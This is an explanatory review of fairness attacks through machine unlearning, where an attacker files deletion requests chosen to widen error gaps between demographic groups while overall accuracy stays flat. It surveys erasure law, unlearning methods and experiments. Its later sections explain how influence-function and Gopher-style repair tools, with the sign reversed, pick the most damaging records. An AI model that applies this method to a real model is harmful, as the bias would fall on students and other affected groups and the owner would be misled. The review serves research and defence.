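# Attacks that use machine unlearning requests to widen gaps between groups while accuracy holds

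## What is a selective forgetting attack on fairness?

Machine unlearning, which some researchers call selective forgetting, means updating a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training records no longer influence it. Researchers developed it largely in response to privacy laws that let people have their data erased. In a selective forgetting attack, the attacker manipulates the model only by submitting deletion requests, choosing records whose removal makes the model behave worse in a way the attacker wants. An attack on fairness aims to make the model err more often on one demographic group than on another while its overall accuracy hardly changes. *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this attack, tests it on student records, and provides most of the direct evidence.

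In a hypothetical example, a university trains a classifier to predict which students will pass a course. Staff test it on 100 women and 100 men, and it gets 16 of each wrong. Weeks later, a batch of deletion requests arrives. Every request is valid, so the staff remove the records and update the model. On the same 200 students, the new model gets 10 women and 22 men wrong. Its accuracy is still 84%, so anyone who checks only that figure will see no change. The setting is close to the real experiments, since one of the three datasets that Qian and colleagues used holds records of 21,562 Open University students, with pass or fail as the outcome to predict.

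### Why deletion rights reach trained models

*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" if certain grounds apply. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds, including withdrawn consent and data that the organisation no longer needs for its original purpose. Two of the five exceptions to this right could matter to a university, since they cover tasks in the public interest and research that the erasure would seriously impair. A European university could therefore refuse some of the requests in the example.

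The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives California residents a similar right against businesses, which have 45 calendar days to respond and can extend that to 90. The law covers for-profit companies above certain thresholds and generally excludes nonprofits and government agencies, according to the California Attorney General's guidance page *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, updated in August 2026. The law is therefore more likely to cover a commercial learning platform than a university.

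Most organisations receive very few erasure requests. European regulators questioned 764 organisations, and the EDPB found that most had received none in two years, while about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Universities may receive more. Hutt, Das and Baker (2023) report in *The Right To Be Forgotten and Educational Data Mining* that one American university, where one of them helps to handle such requests, has had dozens from EU citizens, with new batches every month. They acknowledge that this is an anecdote, but it makes the batch in the example plausible. They add that many organisations, including their own universities, apply the right to everything a learner generates, including clicks in an online course. As far as they know, no court has tested that reading.

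Article 17 refers to personal data but does not mention trained models. Researchers extend the duty to models because a model can memorise parts of its training data, so information deleted from a database may still be recoverable from the model. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) start from this concern in *Machine Unlearning*. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, cite a Google text-completion system that had picked up credit card numbers from personal emails.

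The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the deleted records, but the owner then has to repeat the whole training run for every request, even if only one person has asked to leave. Retraining also requires the original data, which privacy rules may not allow the owner to keep indefinitely, as Warnecke and colleagues note. Training time is a weak objection for the models in the student experiments, since a logistic regression on 480 students, the smallest of the three datasets, retrains in seconds on an ordinary laptop. Bourtoule and colleagues had in mind large neural networks, which take far more computation to retrain.

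Researchers divide unlearning methods that take less computation than full retraining into exact and approximate. The initial parameters and the order of the data vary randomly between training runs, so the same data can produce many different models, and the definition of exact unlearning compares distributions of models. A method is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set, which is the data requested for removal. An approximate method only has to come close. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, point out that "the same" can refer to the models' parameters or to their outputs, since two networks with different parameters can give identical outputs. None of these definitions includes fairness, so a method can meet the strictest of them and still leave the owner with a model that errs far more often for men than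 for women.

### Four unlearning methods

Qian and colleagues ran their attack against four unlearning methods. One is exact and works by partial retraining, while the other three are approximate and adjust the trained model's parameters.

**SISA.** The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed it as a way to confine each record to a small part of the system, and the owner has to set it up before any request arrives:

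1. Split the training data into $S$ shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, and let no information pass between these models.
3. Within a shard, introduce the data in $R$ slices. Train on the first slice and save the parameters, then continue on the first and second slices together and save again, and so on to the last.
4. To classify a new student, take a majority vote of the shard models.

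When an unlearning request comes in, the owner finds the shard and slice that hold the record, restores the parameters saved just before training on that slice, and retrains from there without the record. The other shard models were not trained on the record, so they don't need retraining.

For a single request this can be up to $S(R+1)/2$ times faster than full retraining, or 510 times for 20 shards of 50 slices each. The speed-up shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With the same layout, Bourtoule and colleagues found a speed-up of 4.63 times for eight requests on a dataset of customer purchases. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that changes to as few as 150 records can affect all 20 shards. A large malicious batch would therefore also remove much of the speed-up, regardless of its effect on fairness.

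**First-order updates.** Warnecke and colleagues change the parameters in one step:

$$\theta^{u} = \theta^{*} - \tau\,\big(g(\tilde Z) - g(Z)\big), \qquad \text{where } g(A) = \sum_{z \in A} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, \theta^{*})$$

The trained model has parameters $\theta^{*}$, and unlearning changes them to $\theta^{u}$. $Z$ is the set of affected records as used in training, and $\tilde Z$ contains their corrected replacements. The loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ grows as the model's prediction for record $z$ gets worse. Its gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ points in the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. For any set of records $A$, $g(A)$ is the sum of their loss gradients at $\theta^{*}$. The unlearning rate $\tau$ is a small positive number that sets the step size.

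Ordinary training moves the parameters against the gradient, so that the model fits a record better. The formula does this for the corrected records and does the reverse for the originals. If the owner deletes whole records, there are no corrected versions. The set $\tilde Z$ is then empty, and the update reduces to

$$\theta^{u} = \theta^{*} + \tau\, g(Z),$$

which pushes the parameters in the direction that makes the model fit the deleted records less well. The method is fast, but the owner has to choose $\tau$. Too small a value leaves much of the records' influence in place, and too large a value damages the model. Qian and colleagues set it to 0.00002 and used this method for most of their experiments.

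**Second-order updates.** Warnecke and colleagues also give a version that needs no unlearning rate:

$$\theta^{u} = \theta^{*} - H_{\theta^{*}}^{-1}\,\big(g(\tilde Z) - g(Z)\big)$$

The only new symbol, $H_{\theta^{*}}^{-1}$, is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $\theta^{*}$. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives a longer step in directions where the loss curves less, which approximates how far the best parameters would shift if the owner changed the data and retrained. The idea comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how altering or removing a training record would change a model.

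Building and inverting the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, takes time on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ and memory on the order of $p^2$ for $n$ records and $p$ parameters. Warnecke and colleagues could do this for a linear model with about 2,000 parameters, after which unlearning took less than a second. For a network with 3.3 million parameters, they had to approximate the inverse. The approximate update took under 30 seconds, but their proof that the result stays close to retraining applies only to models with a strongly convex loss, such as logistic regression, so it does not cover deep networks.

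**Unrolling SGD.** Thudi and colleagues work from the training run itself. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network in many small steps, each of them against the gradient on a small batch of data. Thudi and colleagues expand the whole sequence of steps around the initial weights $w_0$ and arrive at

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_0,\,\hat x_i} + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i),$$

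where $w_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\hat x_i$ is the batch at step $i$. The terms $f(i)$ correct for the fact that each step starts where the earlier ones ended. In the first sum, every gradient uses the same starting weights, so the order of the data makes no difference and a record $x^{*}$ adds one identical gradient for each pass through the data. The owner can cancel these contributions by adding

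$$\frac{\eta m}{b}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_0,\,x^{*}}$$

to the final weights, with $m$ the number of passes and $b$ the batch size. Qian and colleagues tried this method on a dataset of 649 students, with a learning rate of 0.001, 100 passes and batches of 256, so each deletion adds about 0.0004 times one gradient.

The record's traces in $f(i)$ stay in the model. They depend on the order of the data, and computing them all can take as much computation as retraining. Unrolling SGD and the first-order update both add back gradients of the deleted records, but Unrolling SGD computes those gradients at the initial weights, while the first-order update uses the final weights.

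### Measuring the gap

Judging whether a model treats groups unequally requires a sensitive attribute and a rule for comparing the groups. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or disability, that defines the groups. Let $S$ be this attribute, with values $a$ and $b$. Let $Y$ be the actual outcome, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $\hat Y$ be the model's prediction.

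Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires the model to predict a pass equally often in both groups:

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = a) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = b).$$

Equalized odds takes account of how the students actually did. It requires, for both $y = 1$ and $y = 0$,

$$\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = a, Y = y) = \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = b, Y = y).$$

With $y = 1$ this compares true positive rates, the share of passing students whom the model correctly expects to pass. With $y = 0$ it compares false positive rates, the share of failing students whom the model wrongly expects to pass. Qian and colleagues measure departures from equalized odds with the absolute equalized odds difference, or AEOD:

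$$\text{AEOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \big|\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = a, Y = y) - \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = b, Y = y)\big|$$

It runs from 0, for no gap, to 1. Suppose that the university's model, after the deletions, gives these results for the 100 women:

| Women | Predicted pass | Predicted fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Failed (40) | 4 | 36 |

and these for the 100 men:

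| Men | Predicted pass | Predicted fail |
|---|---|---|
| Passed (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Failed (50) | 12 | 38 |

The true positive rate is 54/60 = 0.90 for women and 40/50 = 0.80 for men, a gap of 0.10. The false positive rate is 4/40 = 0.10 for women and 12/50 = 0.24 for men, a gap of 0.14. AEOD is the average of the absolute values of the two gaps, 0.12. Without the absolute values, the average would be only 0.02 in size, because women have the higher true positive rate and men have the higher false positive rate, so the gaps would largely cancel.

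The same model looks quite different under demographic parity. It predicts a pass for 58% of women and 52% of men, a gap of 0.06. A perfect predictor would have a larger gap, 0.10, since 60% of these women and 50% of these men actually passed. Equalized odds seems the better choice for a pass/fail predictor because a model that is right about everyone satisfies it.

Qian and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of their three datasets, and before any attack the AEOD for gender was between about 0.03 and 0.11. The invented model's AEOD is slightly higher than any of these. AEOD also varies a lot when groups are small. In the tables above, one more wrong prediction among the men who failed would raise it by 0.01, so small changes on a dataset of a few hundred students mean little.

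### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attack involves the owner of a well-trained model and an attacker who poses as someone whose data was used to train it. The attacker can only send unlearning requests. These can ask the owner to remove entire records (whole unlearning) or to remove or change part of the information in a record, such as a student's race (partial unlearning). The attacker looks for a batch of requests that widens the gap between groups without hurting the model's fit to the remaining data, because a visible drop in performance might alert the owner.

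Qian and colleagues consider two levels of attacker knowledge. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters. In the black-box setting, which they regard as more realistic, the attacker has no prior knowledge of the model. The attacker instead trains surrogate models, uses them to work out the unlearning requests, and sends those requests to the real model's owner.

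It is less clear how one attacker would get control of enough records. Article 17 gives people a right over their own data only. According to the California Attorney General, a business in the state must verify that a deletion request comes from the person concerned, and it may ask for signed permission if an authorised agent files the request. An attacker would need many accounts, a group of cooperating students or permission to act as their agent. Qian and colleagues do not model this step. Their version of partial unlearning also lets the attacker choose small changes to the values in a record. Legally, this looks more like a request for correction than one for deletion, and the CCPA's right to correct covers only inaccurate information.

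A selective forgetting attack can succeed even if every training record was genuine and every test input is untouched. This distinguishes it from two better-known kinds of attack. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data before the model learns from it. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the inputs it classifies. Reviews of the field have paid little attention to the fairness version. Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure is Forgetting?*, sort 32 papers on unlearning and security into four classes of attack: backdoors, which plant a hidden trigger in a model; membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data; adversarial attacks; and inversion attacks. None of these classes is for attacks on fairness.

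## How can deletions widen the gap between groups while accuracy stays the same?

Overall accuracy is an average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size, so a loss in one group can cancel a gain in another. In the university example, the groups were the same size, and six fewer errors among the women offset six more among the men. If one group is much smaller than the other, a slight improvement in the large group can offset a serious loss in the small one.

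### The arithmetic of a hidden gap

Suppose a model makes predictions for 10,000 students, 8,000 in a large group and 2,000 in a small one, and gets 15% of each group wrong. After a batch of deletions, the error rate falls to 14% in the large group and rises to 19% in the small group. The model still makes 1,500 errors in total, so its accuracy stays at 85%.

| | Large group (8,000) | Small group (2,000) | All students |
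|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before | 1,200 (15%) | 300 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Errors after | 1,120 (14%) | 380 (19%) | 1,500 (15%) |

The total is still 1,500 errors, but the gap between the groups has grown from 0 to 5 percentage points.

In general, let $p$ be the small group's share of the population, and let $e_L$ and $e_S$ be the error rates of the large and small groups. The overall error rate is

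$$E = (1-p)\,e_L + p\,e_S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta E = (1-p)\,\Delta e_L + p\,\Delta e_S.$$

Suppose that the owner investigates only if overall error rises by more than some tolerance $t$. If the large group's error rate does not change, the small group's can rise by as much as

$$\Delta e_S = \frac{t}{p}$$

before anyone looks. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a group that makes up 20% of the population can lose 5 points of accuracy, and a group that makes up 2% can lose 50. If the large group's error rate also falls by $d$, the small group can lose even more, and the gap can widen by $(t+d)/p$. In the table above, $t$ is 0, $d$ is one point and $p$ is 0.2, which gives the 5 points. These are limits on what the accuracy figure would allow. An attacker may not be able to find deletions that reach them.

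The obvious precaution is to check each group's accuracy separately. That catches the case above, but it can still miss a violation of equalized odds, because accuracy adds together two kinds of error that equalized odds keeps apart. Consider a group with 1,000 students who pass and 1,000 who fail:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Passing students predicted to fail | Failing students predicted to pass | Accuracy |
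|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.85 | 0.15 | 150 | 150 | 85% |
| After | 0.75 | 0.05 | 250 | 50 | 85% |

If the other group stays at 0.85 and 0.15, accuracy is unchanged for both groups. Their true positive rates and false positive rates now each differ by 0.10, so AEOD rises from 0 to 0.10. That is near the top of the range Qian and colleagues measured on their student models before any attack.

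Who loses from this shift depends on how the university uses the predictions, even though AEOD is 0.10 regardless. If it offers places on an advanced course to students predicted to pass, another 100 capable students in this group miss out. If it offers tutoring to students predicted to fail, the group gains, because another 100 of its struggling students get help.

### Why removing records shifts the errors

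A deletion request changes only the training data, so any widening of the gap must come from how the model fits the remaining records. One cause is that a group has fewer examples. Training minimises a loss summed over all records, so a group that loses half its records has half its former weight in that sum. If the same features predict the outcome differently in two groups, a shared model's fit falls between them and moves towards the group with more records.

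In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up about 0.8% of the training images. They then deleted half of the images of blond men and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on blond men in the test set fell from 40.6% to 34.4%, and the equalized odds gap between men and women rose from 24.2 to 27.0 points, but overall test accuracy stayed at 95.9%. If blond men are about as rare in the test set, a 6.2-point drop in their accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.05 points, which is too small to show after rounding.

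The same researchers got a larger effect on FairFace, a dataset of faces, with a model that predicts age. After they deleted half of the images of African-American people aged 20 to 29, accuracy on that group fell from 71.2% to 58.7%, while overall accuracy fell only from 57.2% to 56.5%. The effect depends heavily on the group's size. On CelebA, reducing blond men from 0.8% of the data to 0.1% lowered accuracy on them by about 20 points, but reducing women without blond hair from 44% to 7% had only a mild effect on accuracy for that group.

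Deleting blond men also lowers the proportion of men in the data who are blond. This change in label rates is a separate cause of the shift, and for logistic regression its effect can be worked out exactly. At the best-fitting parameters the gradient of the training loss is zero, which means that

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat p_i)\,x_i = 0,$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of student $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability of a pass. The equation holds for each feature separately. If one feature is 1 for men and 0 for women, the average predicted probability among the men in the training data has to equal the share of them who actually passed. (A penalty on large parameters, which many owners add, makes this approximate.)

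Suppose the training data has 1,000 men, of whom 500 passed, and 100 of the men who passed have their records deleted. The pass rate among the remaining men is 400 out of 900, or 44%, so the retrained model's average prediction for them must also be 44%. If the 100 were a random sample of the men who passed, retraining lowers each man's predicted odds of passing by about a fifth. A man whose predicted chance was 52% is now at 46%, so the model now predicts that he will fail, although neither he nor the true pass rate among men has changed. Leaving gender out of the features weakens the effect but may not remove it, because other features are often correlated with gender.

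Accuracy changes little because the predictions that flip are for students near the decision boundary. These students have about a 50% chance of passing, so the model is wrong about roughly half of them whichever way it classifies them. Moving the boundary past them replaces one kind of error with a nearly equal number of the other.

This can be made precise. In a group where a share $\pi$ of students pass, let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of the model's scores among students who pass and students who fail. If the model predicts a pass for every score above a cut-off $c$, and $A$ is its accuracy on the group, then

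$$\frac{dA}{dc} = (1-\pi)f_0(c) - \pi f_1(c), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{TPR}}{dc} = -f_1(c), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{FPR}}{dc} = -f_0(c).$$

At the cut-off with the highest accuracy, $dA/dc$ is zero but the derivatives of the true and false positive rates are not. A small shift $\delta$ from that cut-off therefore changes both rates in proportion to $\delta$, but accuracy only in proportion to $\delta^2$.

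Suppose that half the group passes, that the scores of passing and failing students follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model starts at the rates in the earlier example, 0.85 and 0.15. The other group does not change.

| Shift in the cut-off | AEOD | Loss of accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.023 | 0.12 points |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.047 | 0.48 points |

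Doubling the shift doubles the gap and quadruples the loss of accuracy. If this group is a fifth of all students, even the larger shift lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This assumes that the model starts near the most accurate cut-off for the group. If it starts far away, a shift could noticeably raise or lower accuracy.

Deletion can also narrow a gap. If the 100 deleted men had all failed, the retrained model would rate men more favorably, which would shrink the gap if men had been at a disadvantage before. An attacker would have to pick records whose deletion widens the gap.

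### What skewed deletion does when nobody optimises it

The earliest experiments on deletion and fairness date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, trained small neural networks, with a single hidden layer, on three standard datasets:

- Adult has 48,842 census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
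- Bank has 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns, and the model predicts whether a client will take out a term deposit.
- COMPAS has 7,215 records of criminal defendants, and the model predicts whether they will reoffend.

They compared full retraining with SISA, which retrains only the affected shards, and with an approximate method called AmnesiacML. During training, AmnesiacML stores the parameter changes that each batch of data produces. To delete a record, the owner subtracts the changes produced by every batch that contained it.

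First they deleted 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training records uniformly at random. Fairness showed no clear trend across the datasets, although AmnesiacML seemed somewhat more prone to losing fairness and the results on Bank varied a lot. This is expected because uniform deletion leaves each group's share of the data and its label rates roughly unchanged.

Next they deleted half of one group, either the privileged or the unprivileged one. Retraining still changed fairness only weakly, and AmnesiacML gave similar results. One likely reason is that they did not select by outcome within the group, so its label rates would have stayed about the same. Accuracy and F1 score, another measure of performance, always changed by less than 5%. By the formula above, though, allowing overall accuracy to fall by 5 points would let a group that makes up a fifth of the population lose 25 points.

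SISA did best in this test when the owner put the records of the group likely to request deletion into the same shards, coming closest to equal rates of favourable predictions in nine of ten combinations. This only works if the owner knows in advance which group will ask. Zhang and colleagues leave explaining the advantage to future work.

An example from the same year suggests that deletion within one group can have a larger effect than this. In *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues also used COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute. They randomly deleted up to 50% of the white defendants, who were the minority in their data, and both the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap widened. They call this a toy example and plot only the two gaps, so it gives no evidence that accuracy held. The axis of their plot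 is marked from 0.25 to 0.35, so the model was already treating the groups very differently before any deletions.

Stronger and more recent evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (Orsingher, De Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces FAIRGET, a benchmark of 4,000 fictitious people with 40,000 generated face images and about 225,000 questions and answers about their lives. The faces are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers use half of the people for training and unlearning, and test whether the model has become biased on the faces of the other half, who never appear in training.

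Here a group combines a visible attribute with a fact from the person's profile, such as men with right-wing views. Orsingher and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on the fictitious people, then retrained them without half of one group. They measured the gap by demographic parity on the unseen faces. For right-wing men, this is the difference between how often the model calls a man right-wing and how often it calls anyone else right-wing. The table gives the results of plain retraining, in percentage points.

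| Model | Half of this group deleted | Correct answers about the remaining people | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Right-wing men | 67.24 → 67.63 | 4.25 → 30.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adults with low net worth | 67.23 → 66.26 | 4.35 → 17.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tall women | 67.96 → 66.67 | 6.99 → 14.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Single Asian people | 67.98 → 65.85 | 4.64 → 6.36 |
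| Idefics3-8B | Right-wing men | 64.78 → 60.77 | 7.08 → 22.00 |
| Idefics3-8B | Adults with low net worth | 64.97 → 63.98 | 0.78 → 12.99 |

The gap grew in every row, and in the first row it grew by 26 points while accuracy rose slightly. These results come from full retraining, the usual gold standard for unlearning, so an imperfect unlearning method can't have caused the wider gaps.

Much of the wider gap comes from the changed label rates. The researchers assigned political views at random, so a face carries no information about them, and the model can only rely on how common each view was among similar faces in training. If half of the men were right-wing at first, only a third of them are after the deletion, a 17-point difference from the women. With more than two political leanings, the difference would be smaller. The retrained Qwen model had a gap of 30 points, so it seems to have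 exaggerated the difference in the data, as a model that tends to give the most common answer would.

The accuracy column, however, covers people in the model's training data, while the gap column covers people outside it. The attack on student data is closer to the case of an ordinary classifier that keeps its accuracy on new people.

Orsingher and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, FAUN (Fair Activation UNlearning), which is meant to avoid the bias without needing to know anyone's group. It works on the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes as it processes an input:

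1. For each person to be forgotten, average the activations over that person's records. The difference from the average for the remaining people gives a direction associated with that person.
2. Remove the part of this direction that seems to carry group information. When most requests come from one group, the average activation of the whole forget set is a rough guide to what that group has in common, so FAUN discards the components that align with it most.
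3. Add what is left of the direction to the activations for the remaining people's records, and train the model to give the correct answers for those remaining people anyway. The model learns to disregard the signal that identified the forgotten person.

For right-wing men on the Qwen model, FAUN brought the gap down to 0.18 points, compared with 30.42 after retraining. Step 2 is essential, because without it the gap was 23.32. But FAUN forgets less than retraining does. The original model answered 74.91% of questions about the deleted people correctly, the retrained model 17.20% and the FAUN model 34.83%. FAUN may narrow the gap partly by leaving some of the deleted data's influence in place.

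The comparison with SimNPO, a leading unlearning method, is also weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction gives a gap of 6.35 for FAUN and 25.19 for SimNPO, but these figures come from different experiments on Idefics3. For right-wing men, the gap was 1.02 with FAUN and 25.19 with SimNPO. For adults with low net worth, it was 6.35 with FAUN and 4.90 with SimNPO, so SimNPO was slightly fairer there.

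An owner would have a good chance of noticing either method because it also lowered the model's score on the cognition part of MME, a general test for models that handle images and text. After the Qwen model unlearned half of the right-wing men, that score fell from 671.8 to 485.7 with FAUN and to 478.6 with SimNPO.

*Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence about the attack, because the researchers deleted no training records and left the model's trained parameters unchanged. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, to sort CelebA faces into four categories: young women, young men, old women and old men. They then made it "forget" young women, in one version by setting the numbers that represent the phrase "a photo of a young woman" to zero.

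With the "young woman" category gone, the smallest CLIP model's accuracy on old women rose by 71 points, while its accuracy on young men rose by less than one. The model had evidently been labelling many old women as young women, and "old woman" was the next best match. Haruna and colleagues trace the pattern to CLIP's internal representations, in which young women are closer to old women (cosine similarity 0.945) than to young men (0.885).

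This suggests that when a model loses accuracy on one group, most of the resulting change falls on the groups it represents most similarly. Accuracy on young women, who make up more than half of the test images, fell from 98.76% to zero. Weighting each group's change by its size gives a drop of about 44 points in overall accuracy, which the model's owner would easily notice. The remaining groups did not lose accuracy in this version, but some did under the other two methods. For example, removing young women's typical features from every image lowered accuracy by 30 points on young men and 34 on old men.

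### Who asks for deletion?

These experiments assume that requests come mostly from one group. If that happens in practice, a model could become less fair even without an attacker. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, argue that we should not expect real requests to be uniformly random, although researchers often test unlearning methods that way. People's wishes, characteristics and social circles all affect who asks. In one of their hypothetical cases, a guild of romance authors votes that all its members will request deletion together. This argument gives good reason to expect skewed requests but does not measure the skew.

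De Min and colleagues cite two findings as evidence that some groups request deletion more often than others, but the original sources don't support either finding well.

According to the first paper, 44.4% of unlearning requests to news websites relate to professional wrongdoing or crime. It attributes this figure to Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019). Their paper, *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, analysed requests to Google Search. Between May 2014 and May 2019, 502,648 people and organisations asked Google to stop listing about 3.2 million web addresses in results for a person's name. The requests went to Google, not to the news sites, and concerned search results, not training data. The 44.4% also describes the subject of the pages, which reveals little about whether the people asking were mostly men or women, rich or poor.

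Google's records could not settle that question because they have no field for race, gender, income or education. Reviewers did note whether a requester was, for example, a private individual (84.3% of the addresses), a minor (5.6%) or a politician or government official (3.5%). Request rates also differed by country. People in France submitted requests covering about 12 addresses per thousand internet users, compared with about 7 in Germany and the United Kingdom.

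The top thousand requesters, 0.2% of the total, accounted for 16.3% of the addresses. Bertram and colleagues report that these requesters were mostly law firms and reputation management agencies. In search, at least, it is normal for one agent to file requests for many people, which is relevant to how an attacker could get control of enough records.

In their study of Adult, Bank and COMPAS, Zhang and colleagues offered a reason to test skewed deletion, which was that wealthier and highly educated people are more likely to request unlearning. They cite a 2001 article on business planning in fast-growing family firms for the claim about wealth and a 2019 survey of Europeans for the claim about education. Their datasets had no suitable information, so they assumed that requests came mostly from one group or the other. De Min and colleagues describe the claim as a second finding of the study,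 but Zhang and colleagues cited it only as a reason for their test.

That survey appears to be the one summarised in the European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), which covered 27,524 people. Among those who had stayed in education until at least age 20, 53% knew what the GDPR was, compared with 36% of all respondents. It is plausible that people who know their rights use them more. Overall, 13% said they had used their right to have their data deleted, but the summary does not break this figure down by education.

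Orsingher and colleagues offer similar support, citing research on how much different people value their privacy, but someone can value privacy highly without filing a request. None of these sources measures which demographic groups ask for their data to be removed from a trained model. Deleting half a group is best read as a stress test, since nobody knows whether ordinary requests would be that lopsided.

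## How does an attacker choose which records to have deleted?

Deleting half of a group takes a lot of requests, many of which do little to widen the gap because some records affect it far more than others. An attacker who can send only a few requests needs an estimate of how much each deletion would change the gap. Researchers who repair biased models need the same estimate, and they had published ways to compute it before anyone described the attack.

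### Scoring one record at a time

Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, use influence functions to estimate how much each training record contributes to the gap between groups. They give every record $n$ a weight $w_n$, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the record is missing. The trained parameters then depend on the weights:

$$\hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_n w_n\, \ell(z_n, \theta).$$

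Setting each weight to 0 in turn and retraining would give the exact effect of every deletion, at the price of one training run per record. The influence function uses the slope at $w_n = 1$ instead:

$$\mathcal{I}_n = \frac{dM}{dw_n} = -\nabla_\theta M(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} g_n$$

Here $M$ is the gap, $g_n$ is the gradient of the loss on record $n$, and $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss. The product $-H^{-1}g_n$ estimates how the best parameters move as the record gains weight, and $\nabla_\theta M$ converts that movement into a change in the gap. (Sattigeri and colleagues define $H$ from the average loss, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.)

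Deleting a record lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the gap is $-\mathcal{I}_n$. Removing a record with a positive score should narrow the gap, so the attacker chooses records with negative scores.

The formula needs a gap that varies smoothly with the parameters. AEOD does not, because it counts pass/fail predictions, which flip suddenly. Sattigeri and colleagues therefore replace each prediction with the model's predicted probability, $h_\theta(x)$:

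$$M(\theta) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(x) \mid S=a, Y=y\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(x) \mid S=b, Y=y\big] \Big|$$

This is a smoothed version of twice the AEOD, computed on held-out data, which gave better results than the training data.

The formula helps explain why random deletion does so little. At the best-fitting parameters the gradients $g_n$ sum to zero, so the scores $\mathcal{I}_n$ do too. To this order of approximation, deleting a batch drawn uniformly at random therefore has an expected effect of zero on the gap. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear trend when they deleted records at random.

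### Repair tools with the sign reversed

To make models fairer, Sattigeri and colleagues take the records with the largest positive scores and add $\sum H^{-1}g_n$ over those records to the parameters. This is the second-order unlearning update with a forget set that the owner has chosen. On Adult, the census dataset, it cut the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01. On a toxic-comment classifier, it cut the gap from 0.246 to 0.011, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments) fell from 58.4% to 57.1%.

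They also prove that if the linear approximation held exactly, dropping every record with a positive score would lower the gap more than dropping any other set. The same proof with the sign reversed shows that dropping every record with a negative score would raise it the most. Their experiments cover only repair, so they don't measure how far an attacker could widen a gap this way.

Other tools score whole sets of records. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built Gopher, a system that looks for the parts of a training set behind a model's bias. For a subset $T$ of the training data, they define its causal responsibility as

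$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{\mathcal{F}(\theta) - \mathcal{F}(\theta_{-T})}{\mathcal{F}(\theta)},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the bias on test data and $\theta_{-T}$ are the parameters after training without $T$. A score of 0.5 means that removing the subset would halve the bias. If the score is negative, removing the subset makes the bias worse. Gopher discards such subsets, and these are the ones an attacker would keep.

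Gopher considers only subsets with a short description, so that a person can inspect them. In a dataset of 1,000 bank customers, women aged 45 and over made up 5% of the training records, and removing them reduced a logistic regression's bias by 55.2%. An attacker doesn't need a short description, and a batch of requests all from women aged 45 and over would be easier to notice.

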